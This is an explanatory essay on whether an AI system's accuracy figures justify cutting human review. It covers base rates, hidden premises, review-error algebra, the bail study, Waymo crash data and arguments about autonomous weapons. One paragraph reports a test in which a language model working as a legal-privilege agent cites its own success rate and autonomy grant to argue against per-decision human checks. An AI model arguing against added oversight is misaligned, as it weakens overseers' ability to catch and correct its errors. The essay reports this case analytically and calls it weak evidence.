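# How good accuracy statistics become the argument for removing human oversight

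## How an accuracy figure becomes a reason to cut human review

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or recommend decisions about individual cases. Social media companies use it to find and remove posts that break their rules. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, to sort patients by urgency and, in a pilot programme in Utah, to renew prescriptions. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, though they learn only whether the approved ones repay. Armed forces use it to assess threats and recommend specific targets, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article on how regulators place people inside such systems.

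In all four fields, people have checked at least some of these decisions. Human review means that a person checks an individual decision before or after it takes effect. Human oversight also includes audits, appeals, monitoring of the whole system and the power to switch it off. Review is the expensive part because its cost grows with the number of decisions. Organisations that want less review often argue that the system now makes no more mistakes than the people who check it.

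### The accuracy argument

Written out in full, with the premises that usually go unstated, the argument runs as follows.

1. The organisation has measured the system's performance.
2. The system errs no more often than the human reviewers do.
3. Review costs money and time.
4. (Hidden) The measurement fits the use.
5. (Hidden) All errors count alike.
6. (Hidden) The performance will last.
7. (Hidden) Review does nothing except correct errors.

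Conclusion: the organisation can end review.

Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made a fairly pure version of this argument in March 2026. The company planned to deploy more advanced AI to enforce content rules across its apps once it had "seen them consistently perform better than our current methods", and to rely less on outside vendors for that work. This would reduce human review but not end it, since Meta also promised that people would still review some content and keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

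A language model can cite its own success rate to argue against adding human review. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a test conversation with a model that acts as an agent for a law firm, deciding which documents legal privilege protects from disclosure. An auditor mentions a colleague's idea that a person should check every decision before the documents go out. The model recommends keeping the existing weekly spot check, cites its "current autonomy grant and success rate", and offers a trial on 500 documents instead. A single test exchange is weak evidence of how often models argue this way.

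### What an accuracy figure counts

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have breast cancer. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that have what the test is meant to detect, which here is 0.6%. A doctor who skipped the test and told all 1,000 women they were healthy would be right 994 times, an accuracy of 99.4%, but would miss all 6 cancers.

Suppose the clinic uses a test that flags 90% of the women who have cancer and clears 95% of the women who do not. The table shows the number of women in each of the four possible outcomes, rounded to whole numbers.

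| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags her | 5 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 55 |
| Test clears her | 1 (false negative) | 944 (true negatives) | 945 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are standard measures calculated from the columns, which separate true cases from non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 95%. Precision and negative predictive value are calculated from the rows, which separate the people the system flags from those it clears. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here about 5 women out of 55, or roughly one in ten. Negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are correct, here 99.9%.

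Accuracy is the share of all women, sick or healthy, whom the test classifies correctly, which is about 95%. A doctor who tells every woman she is healthy is right 99.4% of the time. If the better decider is the one that errs less often, the clinic should therefore drop the test. The negative predictive value is hardly more informative on its own, since that doctor's is also 99.4%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, whereas the two predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease. The relation follows from Bayes' rule:

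precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

If the clinic gives the same test to 1,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, it flags 90 of those women and 45 healthy ones. Precision rises from a tenth to two thirds, although the test has not changed. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* reports that studies have repeatedly shown that most physicians do not know how to calculate the probability of disease after a positive result. There is little reason to expect the managers and officials who read performance reports to do better.

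### The hidden premises

A headline accuracy figure can hide a mismatch between the test and the intended use. The figure describes one set of cases, judged against one set of reference answers, and whoever runs the test chooses both. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable set-ups, and compared the results with labels assigned by human coders. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the set-ups, yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. When Yorke dropped every question on which the set-ups disagreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the increase came from the choice of test cases, so a newer model's score could rise in the same way. An organisation that leaves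 disputed cases out of its test will still have to handle them in use.

Accuracy figures usually compare the system with the reviewers, but the organisation is choosing between the system alone and the system with reviewers. Suppose the system gets 5 cases in 100 wrong and the reviewers, working unaided, get 8 wrong. If the reviewers would catch 3 of the system's 5 errors and change none of its correct answers, review still cuts the errors by more than half. The two separate error rates don't show whether real reviewers would do this well, so the organisation would have to measure how the system and reviewers perform together.

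Almost nobody accepts the premise that all errors count alike once it is spelled out. In the screening example, the test finds 5 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, so a clinic that prefers it to doing nothing has in effect decided that missing a cancer is worse than about ten false alarms. Plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. Other summary scores weight them differently, often without the user noticing. The Youden index, the subject of *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It gives the test 0.85 and the do-nothing doctor zero, which looks far more sensible, but at this base rate it treats one missed cancer as equal to some 166 false alarms (994 divided by 6). That weighting may be right, but choosing it requires a judgement about harm that a statistic cannot supply.

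A designer also cannot simply remove the worse kind of error, because, as Crootof and colleagues point out, the frequencies of different errors are linked. A system that catches more cancerous lesions in photographs of skin will typically also flag more harmless ones. Two decision-makers with the same accuracy can therefore make each kind of error at quite different rates, and their mistakes will affect different people.

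The claim that the performance will last is a forecast. Cases in use may differ from those in the test, a problem known as distribution shift, and may keep changing. Yorke cites earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues in which predictors with similarly strong test results behaved differently in deployment. Volume can change too, because more decisions may be made when decisions become easier to make. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Comparing error rates would not reveal that the public is worse off, because each decision has become more reliable.

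The last hidden premise is that human review only corrects errors. Crootof and colleagues list correction as one of nine roles that a policymaker might want a person to play in an automated decision. A person may also take over when the system breaks down, give reasons to whoever the decision affects, protect that individual's dignity, or take the blame if things go wrong. Policymakers may also want someone to slow the process, help users deal with the system, stand in for human values, or merely keep a job. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the list mixes good reasons with bad ones. Being on the list doesn't make a role worthwhile, but an accuracy figure has no bearing on most of them.

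Human reviewers correct more than factual mistakes. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available if needed. The assumption is harmless for most patients, but it makes the estimate wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who knows the patient would adjust the estimate, even though a test on population data could easily score it as correct.

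### Degrees of human involvement

"Ending review" can mean several different changes, because people take part in automated decisions to different degrees. They are commonly described as in, on or off the loop. The European Commission's summary of expert guidelines on trustworthy AI lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Writers use these terms inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting the arrangements by cause and effect instead, asking what happens if the person does nothing.

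Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. Baum and Laux call this person a "gate". Someone whose signature is compulsory counts as a gate even if signing has become routine.

When a person supervises as a "switch" who can stop or change the outcome, decisions go ahead without their approval. Moving from required approval to this kind of supervision can look like a tiny change. A widely used scale of automation places a computer that acts only if a human approves right next to one that gives the human a limited time to object. But if the supervisor is tired, busy or asleep, the first computer does not act and the second does. An organisation can make this change and still describe the process as having human involvement.

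Later audit happens after the decision has taken effect. Auditors may judge every decision again or only an audit sample, a random selection that they use to estimate the error rate. Their findings can change how the system treats the next person but come too late to prevent the original decision. The distinction depends on whether the decision has taken effect, so Baum and Laux would class even a weekly batch check as supervision if the organisation held the decisions back until the check was over. Organisations can also move from one arrangement to another on a schedule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), for example, moves doctors from approving each renewal, to checking each one afterwards, to sampling 5–10% a month.

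The same person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Saying that "a human is in the loop" is therefore of little use without specifying which decision it refers to.

Without review, the system's output takes effect automatically. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used MIDAS, a system of this kind, to detect fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated determinations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewers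 may have contributed less than this gap suggests, since the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is weak support for human review. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

### Four positions on the argument

Some people argue that if a system really does make fewer errors than people, a human veto makes decisions worse on average, so the system should decide alone. Others might accept this in principle but reply that the accuracy figures do not support the claims made for them, because of what they measure or the conditions in which they were collected. Another objection is that human review was never much of a check, because reviewers approve nearly everything the machine puts in front of them. Some also hold that certain decisions, such as whether to kill someone, need a person however well the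 machine performs.

These positions are not mutually exclusive. One manager may take the charge that human review is hollow as a reason to cut reviewers and save their salaries, while another may take it as a reason to rebuild review so that it works. Rebuilding may also get harder as the systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. As a machine makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones can therefore become harder to find.

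## The case for letting the more accurate system decide alone

The idea that a more accurate method should replace expert judgement, with no expert veto, is older than AI. It took shape in psychology in the 1950s, when the method was a formula that a clerk could work out by hand. Supporters accept that experts know what to measure, but argue that a formula combines the measurements better, and that an expert who adjusts the formula's answer will on average make it worse.

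### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, compared clinicians with statistical rules in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. He found 16 to 20 of them, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

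Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed that even a crude rule could beat human forecasters. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a test in which people forecast the grades of psychology graduate students from ten facts about each, including test scores and college marks. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades (1 would be perfect). A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60. Another formula, built to imitate the forecasters, reached 0.50. It did better than the people it copied because it applied their policy the same way every time, and they did not.

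William Grove and colleagues pooled this research in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than clinicians in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed similarly, which supporters count in favour of mechanical methods because they cost less. Mechanical methods kept their advantage even when the clinicians were more experienced.

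An average over 136 studies is weak evidence about any one task, though, and medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients, and an improvement on one generally came with a worse result on the other. The rules in these older studies were much simpler than a modern system that reads the scan itself, so neither result establishes how well today's AI would do.

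How people compare with algorithms also depends on the test conditions. In an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn straight away whether each prediction had been right, and judges seldom get that kind of feedback either.

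### The bail study

The best-known modern evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases. The algorithm used the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge to predict mainly whether the defendant would fail to return to court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

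Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers got around it because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record. They then had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail, one after another, until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge did. Since the judges had seen similar defendants, the researchers could compare the algorithm's extra jailings with the stricter judge's. The algorithm would have prevented more misconduct with the same number of people in jail.

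In a separate policy simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missed court dates, but violent crime fell as well. The simulated policy could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The judges erred even in cases that were not close calls, releasing almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. More than half of those released failed to appear in court.

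These figures come from a simulation, and they depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. The study also compares the algorithm with judges working without it, so it cannot show how judges would do if they saw the algorithm's score and could overrule it. A judge who jails fewer people than the algorithm would may put more weight on liberty. The researchers held the jailing rate fixed, which separated this preference from skill at ranking defendants by risk. The evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better is strong, but it does not settle how many people a city should jail.

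### When a veto adds errors

Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but his doctor knows that he broke his leg this morning. The doctor should overrule the formula. Similarly, a physician should adjust a risk estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians find too many such exceptions. When they are free to overrule a formula, they introduce more errors than they correct.

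To work out when this happens, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that they overturn.

errors removed = e × c

errors added = (1 − e) × o

Suppose a system decides a fraction e of cases wrongly, and a human reviewer corrects a fraction c of those errors but wrongly overrides a fraction o of the system's correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × o, which is true when e is greater than o ÷ (c + o).

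If reviewers catch half of the machine's errors and overturn 1% of its correct decisions, review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the machine's error rate is about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.51). At an error rate of 0.5%, review removes 0.25 percentage points of error and adds about 1 point. The table shows the effect of the same reviewers over 100,000 decisions as the machine improves. Its last two columns count harm instead of errors, assuming that a machine error left standing does ten times as much harm as a wrong override.

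| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors with review | Harm without review | Harm with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 950 | 3,450 | 50,000 | 25,950 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 | 20,000 | 10,980 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 250 | 995 | 1,245 | 5,000 | 3,495 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 999 | 1,049 | 1,000 | 1,499 |

The cause is again the base rate, since a reviewer is in effect a test for machine errors, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. At a machine error rate of 0.5%, only 250 of the reviewers' 1,245 overrides are right, or one in five. The reviewers are as skilled as they were when the machine erred in 5% of cases and their work cut errors by almost a third.

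If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, review at a system error rate of 0.5% cuts total harm by 30%, although it more than doubles the number of mistakes. The error rate below which review does more harm than good falls to about 0.2%. In general, if a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces total harm when *k* × *e* × *c* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *o*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *o* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override. At an error rate of 0.5%, any *k* above about 4 is enough.

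A defender of the machine has two good replies. First, the ten-to-one ratio supports review on the assumption that wrong overrides are always the less serious kind of mistake. A radiologist who dismisses a correct cancer warning makes the more serious kind, and each such override counts ten times against review. The organisation could avoid this by letting reviewers add warnings but not remove them. Second, the organisation could build the ratio into the machine by lowering the threshold at which it raises a warning, which would avoid some of the more serious errors without employing reviewers.

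The algebra is also a stronger argument against reviewing every decision than against reviewing a selected few. Suppose the machine errs in 0.5% of cases overall, but 80% of its errors fall among the 5% of decisions it is least confident about. Its error rate in that group is 8%, far above the break-even point. If the same reviewers looked only at those cases, they would cut the overall error rate from 0.5% to about 0.35%. This works only if the machine tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and its confident errors would still go unreviewed.

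All of this treats *c* and *o* as fixed, but both may change in practice. If the errors that remain are the hard ones, *c* will fall as the machine improves, and review will stop helping sooner than the table suggests. If reviewers learn to step in only when they are sure, *o* will fall too, which lowers the break-even point. At an *o* of 0.1%, it is 0.2% even when all errors count alike. An organisation that cites only its machine's error rate still needs the real values of *c* and *o*, which can come only from experiments on people working with AI.

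### Cost, access, delay and consistency

Even review that reduces errors may not be worth its price. If each check costs $2 and reviewers catch half of the errors, catching one error costs $80 when the machine errs in 5% of cases and $800 when it errs in 0.5%. A hospital or a benefits agency with a fixed budget could spend that money on something else, which will at some point do more good. If the machine keeps getting better while wages stay the same, this is true even when reviewers are careful and rarely override correct decisions.

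In some places, nobody is available to review the machine's results. The World Health Organization has projected a shortage of around 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. A clinic without a radiologist must choose between having a machine read a scan and having no one read it. If the law there requires a doctor to approve every result, the machine can serve only as many patients as the doctors have time for. This is a strong reason to permit unreviewed use where reviewers are scarce, but a much weaker reason to remove reviewers from a hospital that already employs them.

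Prior approval also takes time. A patient may get worse while waiting, and a post that calls for violence can do most of its damage before a moderator sees it. Sometimes prior approval is impossible, since no one could approve each use of a car's automatic brakes. Auditing decisions afterward causes none of this delay, so the argument applies only to prior approval.

People are inconsistent as well as slow. The economist Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and one judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. A defendant can reasonably call this unfair even if the average decision is sound. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same facts, but it also repeats an error in every similar case, whereas judges would have disagreed with one another. Language models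 are less certain to be consistent, since their answers can change with the set-up, as they did in Yorke's test.

Content moderation can harm the people who do it, because they watch killings and child abuse so that others do not have to. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims from American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Each decision a machine makes alone may spare someone from seeing such material. Some people would still see it while labeling training examples, hearing appeals or checking samples, but ending routine review could greatly reduce their exposure.

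### Driverless cars

The best evidence for this position comes from driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began with employees behind the wheel who could take over, and now carries passengers with no driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its data come from the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of automated vehicles, and from police records for human drivers. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report to the police.

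By this estimate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 instead of an expected 58, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

A company's figures about its own product deserve some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, only 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers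 in the same places. The table shows the underlying rates, as reported by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, beside Waymo's own.

| Type of crash | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
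| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Likely to be reported to police | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in almost every breakdown of the data, but the size of the gain depends on the place and on what counts as a crash. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the variation between cities.

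Supporters conclude that, if the figures hold, people are injured unnecessarily each month that a regulator keeps these cars off the road. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record. Waymo also quotes organisations for people who cannot drive, including blind people and people with epilepsy, that welcome the independence its service offers. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, cautions that an old used car may still cost less than regular robotaxi rides and that human drivers have so far been better at helping passengers with varied needs.

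### What the critics of the Waymo figures say

Streetsblog calls the human driver's record far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair defence of the claim that replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would be safer in a robotaxi than driving.

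Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has made a longer list of objections. The notes to *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a Center for Auto Safety podcast episode, mention weak human baselines, the role of remote operators, and the danger to other road users when a robotaxi stops or brakes for no reason. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so a total built up over years covers many versions of the driver, including some no longer on the road.

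Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with no one inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. These empty miles surely lower Waymo's injury rate, but a rough calculation suggests that they cannot explain the whole gap with human drivers. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and every injury crash had happened on the other half, filling the empty cars would double the rate to 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate. Passengers would also make little difference to how often the cars hit pedestrians.

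The objection about scale is harder to answer. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over Waymo's whole record, too few for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will take years to learn how safe the cars are at scale. He argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that every tenfold growth in a fleet turns a new set of unusual situations into real problems. Waymo's results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are.

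A good safety record may not hold outside the conditions that produced it. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its headline crash reductions apply only to surface streets. According to the Center for Auto Safety's episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock. The episode's notes also repeat a complaint that Waymo's statistics exclude crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but the current figures report both.

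Crash rates also leave out harms that involve no crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their years of safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft to distinguish preventing crashes from keeping riders safe. A passenger can be in danger without a crash, and a human driver might have noticed.

These objections limit the claim but don't overturn it, and few other uses of AI have evidence this good. Crashes leave visible damage whether or not anyone is supervising the car, so Waymo could still count mistakes after removing its drivers. Its cars have also driven far enough that chance is unlikely to explain why they had about 180 injury crashes when more than 1,000 were expected. Federal rules require operators to report crashes, so IIHS could recount them using its own definition. But companies don't have to disclose mileage. Waymo does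 so voluntarily and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo's cars have no human driver, but people still oversee them. Waymo's staff assess each software release before it goes on the road, federal regulators collect crash reports and use them to enforce recalls, and California officials could order the cars off the freeway.

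## The case that some decisions need a person however accurate the machine is

Waymo's figures support a claim about how many people get hurt. Some people object to unreviewed decisions on other grounds. They argue that someone must answer for a harm, that no machine may decide to kill, that institutions owe people a judgement on their own case, or that people must be able to dispute a decision. A lower error rate does not rebut any of these objections. Some of them require a person to be involved before the decision takes effect, while others require only that people can reach a person afterwards.

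### Harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for

Even a machine that errs once in a thousand decisions will harm someone, and that person may want to know who is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines cause. The argument starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. Ordinary machines fit this view well. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is to blame.

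A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from a building's traffic to cut waiting times, and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour while an important meeting goes ahead. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some errors were also bound to happen because it learned by trial and error. A statistic such as "97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance" doesn't guarantee that a given lift will not err, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when one does.

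Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. An expert who confirmed each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but if experts were available, nobody would need the program. Matthias thinks society cannot give such machines up, and concludes that it must adapt its moral practice and laws, not that a person should check every decision. The argument fits many current systems less well, because their makers fix the program before release. They still can't foresee every output of a trained network, but they choose when to release it and for what use.

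Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses this gap in responsibility to argue against using such machines in war. On this view, a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because killing people without that accountability treats them like vermin. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers did not choose the attack, and a truly autonomous system may always make choices they did not intend. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. The machine picked it, but Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame only something that can be punished, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the case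 to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them.

The argument applies only to a machine that chooses for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is only occasionally unpredictable may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order knows that shells can miss and is responsible for the result. If so, a good accuracy figure makes responsibility easier to assign, because a commander who uses a system knowing that it misidentifies one target in fifty has accepted that risk.

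Others would fill the responsibility gap by law or by agreement. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, discussed several options. Armies could name the responsible person before they use a weapon, split responsibility among those involved, or record every lethal use and review all the footage. Manufacturers could pay for damage even if they had not been careless, though victims would often have to sue from another country and without money. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

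These proposals are better at settling who is held liable than who deserves blame. A general who has accepted responsibility for everything in advance still answers for choices made without him or her, although a volunteer can hardly call this unfair. Sparrow also thinks that a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know the reasons for the killing, which a signature given in advance cannot provide.

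Outside war, naming a person who answers for the system and investigating any harm will usually be enough to establish responsibility. The responsibility argument therefore requires someone to accept responsibility before the system goes into use, but doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. Approval may not even establish who is responsible. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires because software has marked another aircraft as hostile. If the marking was wrong, it is unclear that the pilot deserves the blame.

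Utah hopes that its AI prescription renewals will eventually go ahead without a doctor's prior approval. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the state's Medical Licensing Board that wrongly continuing or interrupting a drug can cause serious harm, and that nobody has resolved who would be accountable and liable for it. The college wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone considers reducing physician review. It also argued that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and that a high rate of agreement between the system and doctors does not by itself show that the system is safe.

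Better evidence could resolve the safety concern, but only a rule or a contract could settle who is liable. The college urges the board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, with physician oversight, accountability and reporting of harm in place.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. Asaro holds, largely on legal grounds, that no level of performance would justify replacing the human. The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Even telling fighters from civilians takes judgement, because a civilian who joins the fighting can lose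 protection. To decide whether someone has done so, a soldier must consider how much harm an act would cause, how directly, and in support of which side. Asaro argues that such rules impose a duty to deliberate, which a correct output does not fulfil. In Asaro's view, an officer can pass that duty to a subordinate, who is also a responsible person, but not to a machine.

The 2013 United Nations report assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would save lives on average, and asks whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be wrong. The objection is that a human being has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death, whether the person killed is a civilian or an enemy soldier, and that delegating the decision removes a moment in which someone might hold back. Soldiers sometimes behave far worse than the law allows, but they can also show mercy to a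 person they could lawfully shoot, which a machine built only to meet the legal minimum could not do. The campaign group Human Rights Watch also argues that these weapons would reduce their targets to data points.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that robots might obey the laws of war better than people do. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack those laws forbid. According to Asaro, Arkin also argues that a robot could sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to. The United Nations report adds that robots do not act out of panic, anger or revenge. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. If such machines kill fewer civilians, they look morally preferable, and armies might have a duty to use them.

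Suppose a campaign would kill 20 civilians if people chose the targets and 10 if machines did. Anyone who insists on human decisions then accepts ten more deaths. Asaro denies that armies face this choice, because a soldier could consult software that recognises civilians better than soldiers do and still make the decision. But soldiers may overrule good advice, just as clinicians overrule good formulas. An army could limit the harm by letting soldiers cancel attacks that the software recommends, but not order attacks that it advises against. Soldiers' mistakes would then let some legitimate targets go, which can also lead to deaths, but would not add strikes on civilians.

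Sparrow also expects some kinds of combat, especially in the air, to become too fast to leave time for a soldier's approval, and notes that an enemy can attack the communications link that approval depends on. Once one country can do without human approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

The United Nations report also warns that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. An error rate per strike would not measure that rise.

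Some critics doubt that dignity sets autonomous weapons apart from others. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's later work, calls the distinction between autonomous and widely accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) points out that dignity is an ambiguous concept and that other weapons violate it too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by contrast, argues that favourable accounts of these weapons are too idealised, and that the weapons would weaken their users' moral restraint as killing becomes routine.

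The comparison with existing weapons weakens the idea that each victim now receives individual consideration, because an artillery crew that shells a map reference knows nothing about the people there. It does less to weaken the idea that a person should decide on each attack, since the crew's commander makes that decision. The remaining disagreement is about a premise. Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban, complain that the argument stops at a moral principle that people either accept or reject. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the laws of war.

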